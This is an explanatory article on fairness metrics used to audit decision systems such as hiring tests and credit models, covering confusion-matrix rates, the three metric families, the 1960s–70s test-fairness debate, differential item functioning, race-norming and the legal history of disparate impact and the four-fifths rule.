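# Fairness metrics for auditing machine learning systems: their history and how they measure

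## What a fairness metric measures

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system may be a hiring test, a formula for granting credit, a model that sorts résumés or a group of officials. Computing a metric requires a record of who received which decision and, for most metrics, what happened afterwards. An audit is a systematic test of such a system against a stated standard, done by its owner or an outsider. In *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) put the number of published definitions above 20, most of which combine the same few counts in different ways.

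### Scores, decisions and labels

Many systems compute a score for each person, such as a creditworthiness score from 0 to 100, and then apply a threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no decision. For example, a lender might grant loans to applicants who score 60 or higher. The outcome becomes known later, when the borrower repays or doesn't, or when the new employee does well or badly. The label is the recorded outcome that the auditor treats as the truth.

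Labels are less straightforward than they look. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan analyse Federal Reserve data on American credit scores. The data contain no simple record of default, only whether, within a set period, a person fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection-agency account.

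A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law or the auditor forbids discrimination. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label, and its selection rate is the share who receive the favourable decision. In hiring, a positive label usually means a qualified applicant. In a model that predicts crime, it means a new arrest, so a false positive harms the person concerned instead of giving them an undeserved job.

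### The confusion matrix

When the decision and the label are both yes-or-no, each person falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix.

| | Qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Rejected | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and that 500 of the applicants from A and 200 from B are qualified. In both groups, the system selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

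| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified and rejected (FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected (FP) | 100 | 160 |
| Unqualified and rejected (TN) | 400 | 640 |
| All selected | 500 | 320 |

Each basic group metric takes one or two rates from these counts and requires them to be equal across groups.

| Rate | Formula | A | B | Metric that requires equality |
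|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 32% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% | Equalized odds, together with the true positive rate |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% | Predictive parity |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 80% | 94% | A stricter form of predictive parity |
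| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 80% | 80% | Equal accuracy |

The system's 820 selections satisfy equalized odds exactly but fail two other tests. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 32/50, or 0.64. The four-fifths rule, an American screening rule, flags a practice when this ratio is below 0.8. The selections also fail predictive parity, because 80% of the people selected from A are qualified, compared with only 50% of those from B.

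Equal accuracy also holds, at 80% for both groups, but the mix of mistakes differs. Group A has 100 wrongful rejections and 100 undeserved selections, while group B has 40 and 160. Some researchers use a metric called treatment equality, which compares the ratio of wrongful rejections to undeserved selections in each group. The ratio is 1.0 for A and 0.25 for B, so the system fails again.

*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an identity that explains the pattern. The share of a group that is both qualified and selected equals the true positive rate times the base rate, and it also equals the positive predictive value times the selection rate. For A that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 × 0.5, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.32. When two groups have equal true positive rates but unequal base rates, their positive predictive values, their selection rates, or both must differ.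 The impossibility results published from 2016 onward build on this constraint.

A system can fail every fairness metric at once. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a lender's model approves 60% of orange applicants and 30% of blue applicants. The true positive rates are 70% and 40%, the false positive rates 40% and 20%, and the positive predictive values 78% and 67%. The model is more lenient to orange applicants whether or not they would repay.

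### Three families of metrics

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort the dozens of proposed criteria into three families. In the notation used here, G stands for the group, S for the score, D for the decision and Y for the label. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar | means "given".

Independence, D ⊥ G, requires that the decision be statistically independent of a person's group. For a yes-or-no decision this is demographic parity, P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). Software and papers also call it statistical parity, group fairness and, confusingly, disparate impact, which in law is a doctrine about unequal and unjustified effects. The formula uses no labels, so it can be applied when labels are missing or suspect. It also suits the view that all groups have an equal claim to the favourable decision. But it doesn't measure how well people are selected within each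 group. An employer could choose 400 people from A carefully and 400 from B at random and still satisfy demographic parity, though in the example above only about 80 of the 400 from B would be qualified. An employer who selected exactly the qualified people would take 500 from A and 200 from B, giving an impact ratio of 0.4.

Separation, also called equalized odds, requires the decision to be independent of group among people with the same label (D ⊥ G | Y). Qualified people must have the same chance of selection in every group, and so must unqualified people. Equal opportunity requires this only for the qualified. Balance for the positive and negative class is a looser version of separation for scores. It requires the average score of the qualified to be the same in every group, and likewise the average score of the unqualified. A related metric replaces the label with another trait, such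 as education, and compares selection rates among people with equal schooling. The choice of trait matters because if an employer discriminates by demanding needless degrees, comparing people with the same degrees will hide it.

Sufficiency, Y ⊥ G | S, requires that among people with the same score, the label is positive equally often in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B). This condition is called calibration, although many writers reserve that word for a stricter condition in which the chance of a positive label also equals the score, so that 70% of the people scored 0.7 turn out positive. Scores that meet the weaker condition will meet the stricter one if each score is replaced by the proportion of people with that score who are positive. When a decision takes the place of the score, sufficiency requires both positive and negative predictive values to be equal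 across groups. Predictive parity, as most authors use the term, requires this only of positive predictive values.

Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. For example, a calibrated system might give only three scores, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. In one group of 1,000 people, 300 score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6. In another group of 1,000, 100 score 0.9 and 300 score 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 selects 400 people from each group, which satisfies demographic parity, but 82.5% of those selected from the first group are qualified, compared with 67.5% from the second. A threshold of 0.8 satisfies predictive parity, since 90% of those selected are qualified in both groups, but demographic parity fails because the impact ratio drops to 0.33.

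Models are often calibrated without anyone aiming for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a random forest, a standard model, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness adjustment. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration is therefore a fact about the scores, but may not be evidence that anyone made a special effort to achieve it.

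*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) links each of the last two families to a different point of view. A qualified applicant wants to know the chance of selection for someone like them, which in the example is 80% in both groups. An employer sees only the people already selected, and in the same table half of those from B cannot do the job.

Whether any of these metrics is satisfied depends only on the joint distribution of group, decision or score, and label, which in the example means the eight counts in the table. Two employers with the same eight counts therefore get the same result on every metric, even if one acted out of spite and the other passed on an inequality that arose in the schools. Group rates also cannot explain why a particular applicant was rejected, a gap that *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*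 (2026) aims to fill.

### Differences and ratios

In practice the rates are almost never exactly equal, so the auditor has to express the size of the gap, either as a difference or as a ratio.

The ratio between two groups' rates depends on whether one counts the people accepted or the people rejected, while the size of the difference stays the same. If the selection rates are 98% and 96%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 0.98, which looks close to parity. But the rejection rates are 2% and 4%, so members of the second group are rejected twice as often. Thomas (2009) gives an example from Paetzold and Willborn's *Statistics of Discrimination* in which five pairs of selection rates all have a ratio of 80% but very different rejection rates. Selection rates of 10% and 8% have the same ratio as selection rates of 90% and 72%, but the rejection rates are 90% and 92% in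 the first case and 10% and 28% in the second.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two types of metric relate. If two groups have rates M₀ and M₁, the difference gap is |M₁ − M₀| and the ratio gap is 1 − min(M₀, M₁)/max(M₀, M₁). The ratio gap therefore equals the difference gap divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is always at least as large as the difference gap, and it is much larger when both rates are small. For example, false positive rates of 2% and 1% give a difference gap of 0.01 and a ratio gap of 0.5.

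Yeh and colleagues also drew 1.5 million random models for each of several settings on two datasets, one about reoffending and one about false political statements. For accuracy, which stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, the difference and the ratio were closely related. For error rates, which ranged from 0 to 1, a small difference could occur with nearly any ratio. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to use the difference, and advise researchers who use differences to report both. Until then, researchers seem to have chosen the measure out of habit, since all five author teams they asked had used the difference because earlier papers did.

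Žliobaitė, however, advised against ratios because they are harder to interpret, as Hort and colleagues (2022) note in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Anyone who prefers ratios must still choose which rates to divide, as the example of 98% and 96% shows. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that the subgroups with the widest gaps by difference are not the same as those with the widest gaps by ratio, so the choice of measure affects whom a correction would help.

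### The choices in every audit

An auditor makes several choices before computing any metric, often without stating them. The first is the test population, the people, profiles or images on which the audit computes its numbers. Suppose 600 of the 800 unqualified people in group B had never applied. The same system would then select 200 of 400 applicants from B, the impact ratio would be 1.0, 80% of those selected would be qualified, and every metric in the table would pass, although no qualified person's chances had changed. Recruitment drives and discouraging advertisements both change the pool of applicants in this way. Arrests similarly change who enters the data, though the people arrested did not choose to enter it. Adjusting the data can also mislead. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalize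 the base rates. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but data from audit studies, which are experiments with matched applicants, still showed a gap of about 10%.

The unit of analysis is the level at which the auditor compares groups: one job, one employer, or all of a vendor's clients pooled. If one employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, and another does the reverse, each has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. Pooling can also create a gap that no single employer has, when one group applies more often to employers that select a smaller share of applicants.

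Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues list four open issues with group categories: choosing which groups to protect, collecting sensitive data, merging groups, and accounting for people who belong to several groups at once. An auditor who records sex only as male or female cannot measure how a system treats non-binary people, and a system that treats women and Black people fairly on average may still treat Black women badly. Dividing groups into subgroups may lower the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest but never raises it, because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates.

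The available labels limit which metrics an auditor can compute. An auditor can compute selection rates without any labels. Positive predictive value requires labels only for the people selected, whose work the employer can observe. True and false positive rates require labels for everyone, including rejected applicants whose performance nobody will observe, so the auditor must estimate or assume the missing labels. Labels may also be wrong more often for one group than another. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrants who repaid informal loans that no bank recorded.

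Someone must also choose the metric, with the consequences already described, and set two thresholds, one for where to cut the score and one for how wide a gap is tolerable. A metric gives a number on a continuous scale, with no built-in point at which a gap becomes a concern. *Fair Enough?* (2023) asks whether a 10% difference in acceptance between men and women would be acceptable, and on what grounds anyone could decide.

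A gap between groups can also arise by chance. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare two firms. One hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, but at the small firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. The ratio measures the size of the gap, while a significance test, such as the chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test, estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. A plain chi-squared test puts that probability at about 60% for the small firm and 10% for the large one, so even with 200 applicants the gap is not significant at the customary 5% level. In large samples, even trivial gaps become significant. An auditor who tests many subgroups will also find some that fail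 by chance. At the 5% level, twenty comparisons of groups that the system treats identically will produce one false alarm on average. *Common fairness metrics*, from the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, recommends statistical corrections for this problem.

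## Fairness in school and job tests, 1966 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made the fairness of tests a legal question in the United States. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most universities. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate on the same grounds or by religion or sex. Many colleges and employers relied on standardized tests, and Black applicants scored lower on average than white ones. Psychologists needed a way to tell whether such a gap came from a real difference in what the test measured or from a fault in the test. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, compares the problem to timing two groups of runners, where one group may be faster or the stopwatch used for it may be faulty.

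*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history of research on test fairness, describes the case of Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a job at the electronics company Motorola. In 1964 an Illinois state examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Myart and that its five-minute screening test did not account for applicants' unequal backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test, so it never ruled on whether the test was fair.

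### Guion and Cleary: errors of prediction

In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people who are equally likely to succeed at a job different probabilities of being hired. If p is a person's probability of success, fairness requires P(D = 1 | p, G = A) = P(D = 1 | p, G = B). Nobody observes p, so an employer has to estimate it with a model.

In 1971 Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned the idea into a rule for setting cutoffs. For each group, an employer who will accept a 30% risk of failure finds the score at which the chance of success is 70%, and hires everyone in that group who scores above it. P(Y = 1 | S = s_g, G = g) must be the same for every group g, where s_g is that group's cutoff.

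Anne Cleary, a researcher at Educational Testing Service, which produced the SAT college entrance test, defined test bias by errors in predicted grades. A college can predict an applicant's grade average Y from a test score S with a regression line, Ŷ = a + bS, the straight line that best fits the scores and grades of past students. Cleary called a test biased for a group if the line fitted to everyone consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for that group. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for students who score 500, but those from one group average 2.8. The college will then reject some members of that group who would have done as well as the people it admits. A test is unbiased for groups A and B if E(Y | S = s, G = A) = E(Y | S = s, G = B) at every score s, where E is the average and G is the student's group.

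Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, applied the definition to Black and white students at three integrated colleges. Because most colleges kept no record of race, two judges at the first college classified students from their identification photographs. A third judge settled disagreements, and Cleary checked the results against a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Cleary compared the Black students there with a random sample of white students and a sample matched to the Black students by course and year. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines of Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third college, in the southwest, the lines differed significantly, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the SAT was slightly biased in their favour at that college.

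Cleary's report acknowledged that its three colleges could not represent the whole country. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, compared 13 institutions and found that a single equation did not fit both Black and white students at many of them. But equations suited to white students generally predicted that Black students would do about as well as they actually did, or better. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later and larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

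These results are good evidence against the fear that the SAT made colleges underestimate how Black students would perform. They are weaker evidence that the test was fair, because the studies covered only enrolled students, since rejected applicants have no college grades, and treated grades as an accurate measure of performance even though teachers may grade unfairly.

Overprediction can also occur when a test measures ability equally well in both groups. Suppose ability averages 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, with a variance of 1 in each, and that a score is ability plus random error, also with a variance of 1. A person who scores 1 then has an expected ability of 1 in the first group but only 0.5 in the second, where a score of 1 is more likely to include a positive random error. If grades follow ability, a common prediction line will overpredict the second group's grades.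 The test is therefore biased in favour of the second group under Cleary's definition, but it is fair under a definition that compares people of equal ability, because they have the same chance of any given score regardless of group.

### Thorndike: selected people divided by qualified people

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that earlier discussions had treated the recorded outcome as a perfect, unbiased measure. He also argued that fairness depends more on how a test is used, including where a college or employer sets its cutoffs, than on the test itself. Cleary's focus on the test made sense for someone at a testing company, which cannot know how many places each college will have to fill.

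Thorndike's rule was that each group's share of selections should be in proportion to its share of the people who would succeed. This requires the ratio P(S ≥ s_g | G = g) / P(Y = 1 | G = g) to be equal across groups. In confusion matrix terms, the ratio is (TP + FP) / (TP + FN), the number selected divided by the number qualified.

The system selects 80% of qualified members and 20% of unqualified members in both groups, A and B. Group A has 500 qualified members and the system selects 500 people from it, so the ratio of selected to qualified people is 1.0. Group B has 200 qualified members and the system selects 320 people, so its ratio is 1.6, and by Thorndike's standard the system favours B. The four-fifths rule flags the same selections as disadvantaging B, because B's impact ratio is only 0.64.

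The ratio depends on how many people the employer picks from each group, regardless of which ones. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, warned that an employer could satisfy it while hiring people from two groups with very different chances of success. More members of one group would then fail in training, and the disparity would reappear later.

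Cahan and Gamliel (2006), in *Definition and Measurement of Selection Bias*, also found an inconsistency in Thorndike's ratio, because a selection that satisfies it usually fails the same test applied to rejections. For example, if an employer selects 400 people from A, where 500 are qualified, and 160 from B, where 200 are qualified, the ratio of selected to qualified is 0.8 in both groups. But the ratio of rejected to unqualified is 1.2 in A (600/500) and 1.05 in B (840/800).

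### Darlington's incompatibility result

Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are hard to compare because Cleary's concerns regression lines and Thorndike's concerns proportions. In 1971 Richard Darlington restated both as conditions on correlations. Here ρ_GS is the correlation between group and score, ρ_GY between group and outcome, and ρ_SY between score and outcome. Each of Darlington's four criteria requires a particular value of ρ_GS.

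| Criterion | Required value of ρ_GS | Value for groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cleary's definition | ρ_GY / ρ_SY | 0.54 |
| 2. Thorndike's definition | ρ_GY | 0.31 |
| 3. Group has no link to the score beyond its link to the outcome | ρ_GY × ρ_SY | 0.18 |
| 4. Group and score are uncorrelated | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the decision in place of the score and codes members of A as 1 and members of B as 0. Being qualified then has a correlation of 0.314 with group and 0.582 with the decision. The actual correlation between group and decision is 0.18, so the system meets the third criterion and fails the other three.

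The first three criteria agree only when the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome, and real tests seldom meet either condition. If the first two both hold, then ρ_GY / ρ_SY = ρ_GY, so ρ_SY = 1 or ρ_GY = 0. Pairing the third with either of them gives the same result, as long as the test correlates positively with the outcome. The fourth agrees with the others only if ρ_GY = 0. The impossibility theorems of 2016 are similar results for risk scores.

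As a test's correlation with the outcome falls, the first criterion requires a higher correlation between group and score, and the third requires a lower one. Darlington graphed this for a correlation of 0.2 between group and outcome. In that case, if the test's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, the first criterion requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score, and the third requires 0.1. If the test's correlation with the outcome is below 0.2, the test cannot meet the first criterion, because the correlation between group and score would have to exceed 1. The correlation required by the second criterion is always the geometric mean of those required by the first and third. Darlington saw the second criterion as a halfway position, but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

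### Cole, Linn, and Petersen and Novick

In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Nancy Cole argued that applicants who could succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. This means that the true positive rate, P(S ≥ s_g | Y = 1, G = g), must be equal across groups. Computer scientists reintroduced the condition in 2016 as equal opportunity, which was also Cole's name for it.

Cole calculated how much the choice of fairness definition matters. In one hypothetical case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, but the minority group has lower average test scores and later performance. About 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would succeed if selected.

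| Definition | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Depending on the rule, the number of minority applicants who get a place ranges from four or five to about sixteen, even though the people, test and outcomes are the same. Einhorn and Bass's rule gives the same result as Cleary's in this example.

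Cole argued that the institution gave up little for this gain, because the overall success rate among selected applicants differed only slightly between definitions. In the worst of five cases, the rate fell from 88% under Einhorn and Bass's rule to 81% under Cole's. However, these overall rates don't show the difference between groups. In the case in the table, Cole's figures imply that about 60% of the selected minority applicants would succeed, compared with about 77% of the selected majority applicants.

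If a test predicts performance poorly for one group, Cole's rule requires the employer to select more people from that group, so that its capable members have an equal chance. An employer might find this perverse. Under Cleary's rule and Einhorn and Bass's, the employer would select fewer. Cole thought the institution should bear the consequences of a bad test, since it chose the test.

Also in 1973, Robert Linn set out a condition that requires equal positive predictive values, P(Y = 1 | S ≥ s_g, G = g), across groups. The gap between 60% and 77% violates this condition. Linn did not advocate it, and held that questions of test fairness depend on the specific use of a test. Credit for these ideas was unsettled even then. Lewis attributes Cole's condition to Darlington and Linn's to Einhorn and Bass.

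In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired each condition with its counterpart for rejected or unsuccessful people. One pair requires equal true positive and true negative rates, and the other requires equal positive and negative predictive values. They rejected both pairs, partly because they believed that the first could hold only if the groups had equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is a mistake. For example, groups A and B both have true positive and true negative rates of 80%, but their base rates are 50% and 20%.

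Most of these definitions have modern counterparts.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | Chance of being hired, among people equally likely to succeed | A special case of individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people similarly |
| Cleary, 1966 to 1968 | Average outcome at each score | Sufficiency, for averages |
| Einhorn and Bass, 1971 | Chance of success at the cutoff | Sufficiency, at the cutoff only |
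| Thorndike, 1971 | Number selected divided by number qualified | None in common use |
| Darlington, 1971 | Criteria 1, 3 and 4, stated as correlations | Sufficiency, separation and independence |
| Cole, 1973 | True positive rate | Equal opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | Positive predictive value | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | True positive and true negative rates | Separation (equalized odds) |
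| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Positive and negative predictive values | Sufficiency, for decisions |

Cleary's and Darlington's conditions match the newer ones only approximately, because averages and correlations can be equal across groups even when the full distributions differ. The old and new conditions are equivalent only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

### Why the work stopped

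In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. Research on new definitions then largely stopped. By then psychologists knew that the definitions conflicted, and they could not use further statistics to decide which one to prefer. For example, Lewis ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a large and a small group from one population and compared them by Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's conditions. All three conditions performed about equally well, and Lewis concluded that the choice between them had to be subjective.

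Several of the researchers openly said that definitions of test fairness depend on values. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and should be dealt with explicitly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt traced the definitions to rival ethical positions, such as individualism and proportional representation, and admitted that the two of them could not agree on a definition.

Darlington had already suggested putting the value judgement into the formula. If a college considers a minority student with a grade average of 2.5 as desirable as a majority student with 3.0, it sets a constant k to 0.5 and selects for Y − kG, where Y is the grade average and G is 1 for majority students and 0 for minority students.

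Petersen and Novick argued that group parity was the wrong goal, because the models built on it could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They proposed that institutions maximize expected utility. An institution assigns a value to each possible result and selects a person if the average value, weighted by probability, is positive. If a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth −1, it selects anyone whose chance of success is above one half. If it values the success of a disadvantaged applicant at 2, the threshold for that applicant drops to one third. This method makes the preference for disadvantaged applicants visible, but someone still has to decide what values to assign.

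The formulas received little attention in the public debate. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969, and the NAACP demanded one in 1974 for tests not corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing replied that interviews would allow more subjective bias. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky judged the results of the research disappointing. It had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair, and the profession's idea of fairness often differed from the public's.

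### Differential item functioning

Research on bias in individual test questions continued because it addressed a narrower problem. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* divides studies of test bias by whether they judge a test against an external criterion, such as success in college, or an internal one. Internal checks compare each question with the rest of the test, so they don't require data on how test takers fared afterwards.

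Differential item functioning, or DIF, occurs when people from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering a question correctly. A question has no DIF if P(correct | ability, G = A) = P(correct | ability, G = B) at every level of ability. This condition has the same form as separation, with ability in place of the label and the answer to a single question in place of the decision. Janice Scheuneman published a similar definition in 1979.

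Testers can't observe ability directly, so they usually match people by total score. Suppose 100 people from each group have a low total and 100 from each have a high total. Among the low scorers, 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second answer a question correctly. Among the high scorers, 80 and 60 do. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a standard method, combines the score levels into one odds ratio, Σ(aₖdₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(bₖcₖ/Nₖ). At each level k, aₖ and bₖ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the first group, cₖ and dₖ are the same numbers in the second, and Nₖ is the number of people in both groups. A ratio of 1 means no differential item functioning (DIF). In this example, the ratio is (16 + 16) / (6 + 6), or 2.67, so among people with similar totals, the odds of a correct answer are 2.67 times as high in the first group as in the second.

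Matching test takers by score matters because comparing the groups' overall rates of correct answers can mislead. A question has no DIF if, for example, low scorers in both groups answer it correctly 40% of the time and high scorers in both groups 80% of the time. But if three quarters of the first group and one quarter of the second are high scorers, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second will answer it correctly.

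A high odds ratio is a reason to investigate a question. *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement*, a handbook edited by Dorans and Cook, advises testers to consider the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance, and to review the question for a cause. For example, difficult wording in a mathematics question may put immigrant children at a disadvantage to others who are equally good at mathematics. Statistics seldom detect a question that is merely offensive, so testing companies also have people check for offensive content.

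The method's weakness is that it measures a test partly against itself. If every question is harder for one group to the same degree, that group's totals fall too, and the method flags none of the questions. Cleary reported a related result from an earlier study with Thomas Hilton of the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. They concluded that if the test discriminated, the cause was mainly the test as a whole and not particular sets of questions. DIF can therefore help testers fix individual questions, but it cannot show that a whole test is fair or that a college uses it fairly.

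Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent in machine learning in 2019. They suggested comparing the inputs of people from different groups who receive the same score from a model, such as the incomes of borrowers with the same predicted chance of repaying.

### Race-norming and the 1991 ban

In 1981, when researchers had mostly given up on choosing a definition of fairness, a federal agency put one into practice. The United States Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, began without public debate to convert test scores into percentiles within each applicant's ethnic group. A Black applicant who outscored 70% of Black test takers and a white applicant who outscored 70% of white test takers received the same reported score, even if their raw scores differed.

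The practice became known as race-norming. It keeps the order of applicants within each group. An employer who accepts everyone above the 70th percentile selects about 30% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, the modern metric closest to Darlington's fourth criterion.

By the mid-1980s race-norming had become a heated political issue, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also forbids employers to use different cutoffs on job tests for different races or sexes. When a single cutoff fails Thorndike's or Cole's definition, the usual fix is to give each group its own cutoff, so the act rules that fix out. The act also creates a problem for Cleary's definition, since the remedy for unequal regression lines is a separate equation for each group.

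## The courts and the four-fifths rule, 1971 to 1991

The doctrine of disparate impact began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), a case under Title VII. Under this doctrine, an employer must justify a practice that causes a gap between groups, and the outcome of the case depends on that justification. American courts could therefore apply the doctrine without defining a fair test, a definition psychologists were still debating.

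### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power's station at Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers there only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. It soon let current employees without a diploma transfer to better departments if they passed tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

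Thirteen of the Black employees sued. A federal appeals court found no intent to discriminate and upheld both requirements. The U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute the finding about intent but reversed the ruling. It held that Title VII forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer whose requirement excludes Black workers must show that the requirement relates to job performance. Chief Justice Warren Burger added in the Court's opinion that the law does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

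The Court took its figures for the racial gap from outside sources, not from Duke Power's own applicants. For the diploma, it cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. For the tests, it cited an earlier case in which 58% of white people and 6% of Black people had passed a set of tests that included the same two. The impact ratios are 0.35 and 0.10. The Court did not compute a ratio or set a threshold, and had little need to because the gaps were so wide.

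The evidence about job performance came from the plant itself. White employees who had joined before a diploma was required continued to do their jobs well without one. Non-graduates' share of the white employees promoted between July 1965 and November 1966 was nearly the same as their share of the white workforce.

*Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014) quotes Burger, who in 1971 described the decision as a "sleeper" that had received no public attention. Employers soon had to take it seriously. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper company defended its tests with a study that correlated scores with supervisors' rankings of workers. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied, which made their rankings an unreliable label. The study also used the wrong test population, because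 it covered experienced white workers while the company gave the tests to applicants who were younger, less experienced and often not white.

### The 80% figure

The *Griggs* opinion did not specify how wide a gap has to be. The 80% figure comes from California, whose Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a panel of 32 professionals in 1971 to advise on testing. The panel reportedly chose 80% as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. The commission published the rule in October 1972.

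The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures on 25 August 1978 (EEOC, *Questions & Answers*). The guidelines made the four-fifths rule national. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above that threshold (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

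Suppose an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%), 18 of 40 Black applicants (45%) and 13 of 20 Asian applicants (65%). The four-fifths rule compares each group's rate with the highest rate, here the Asian applicants' 65%, so the impact ratio is 0.92 for white applicants and 0.69 for Black applicants. To meet the threshold, the employer would have to hire at least 52% of the Black applicants, or 21 instead of 18. The group with the highest rate need not be the majority, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticizes fairness software for later dropping this detail.

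An employer whose ratio is below 0.8 must produce evidence that its test measures or predicts job performance, or find another way to select. The Code of Federal Regulations does not require employers to carry out such validity studies when a procedure has no adverse impact, so an employer whose ratio is above 0.8 can use a test unrelated to job performance without a challenge from the agencies.

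The guidelines also contain exceptions, which summaries of the rule often omit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of minority or female applicants atypical.

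The agencies' example of small numbers is an employer who selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67, but the agencies would not ask for validity evidence based on only four selections.

### Standard deviations in court

The Supreme Court used significance testing in 1977 in two cases about intentional discrimination. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. If officials had summoned people without regard to ethnicity, the expected number of Mexican Americans would have been 870 × 0.791, or about 688, with a standard deviation of √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations.

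According to a footnote in the opinion, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" in a large sample would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Lower courts adopted this as a working rule and applied it to disparate impact cases too. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the customary 5% significance level.

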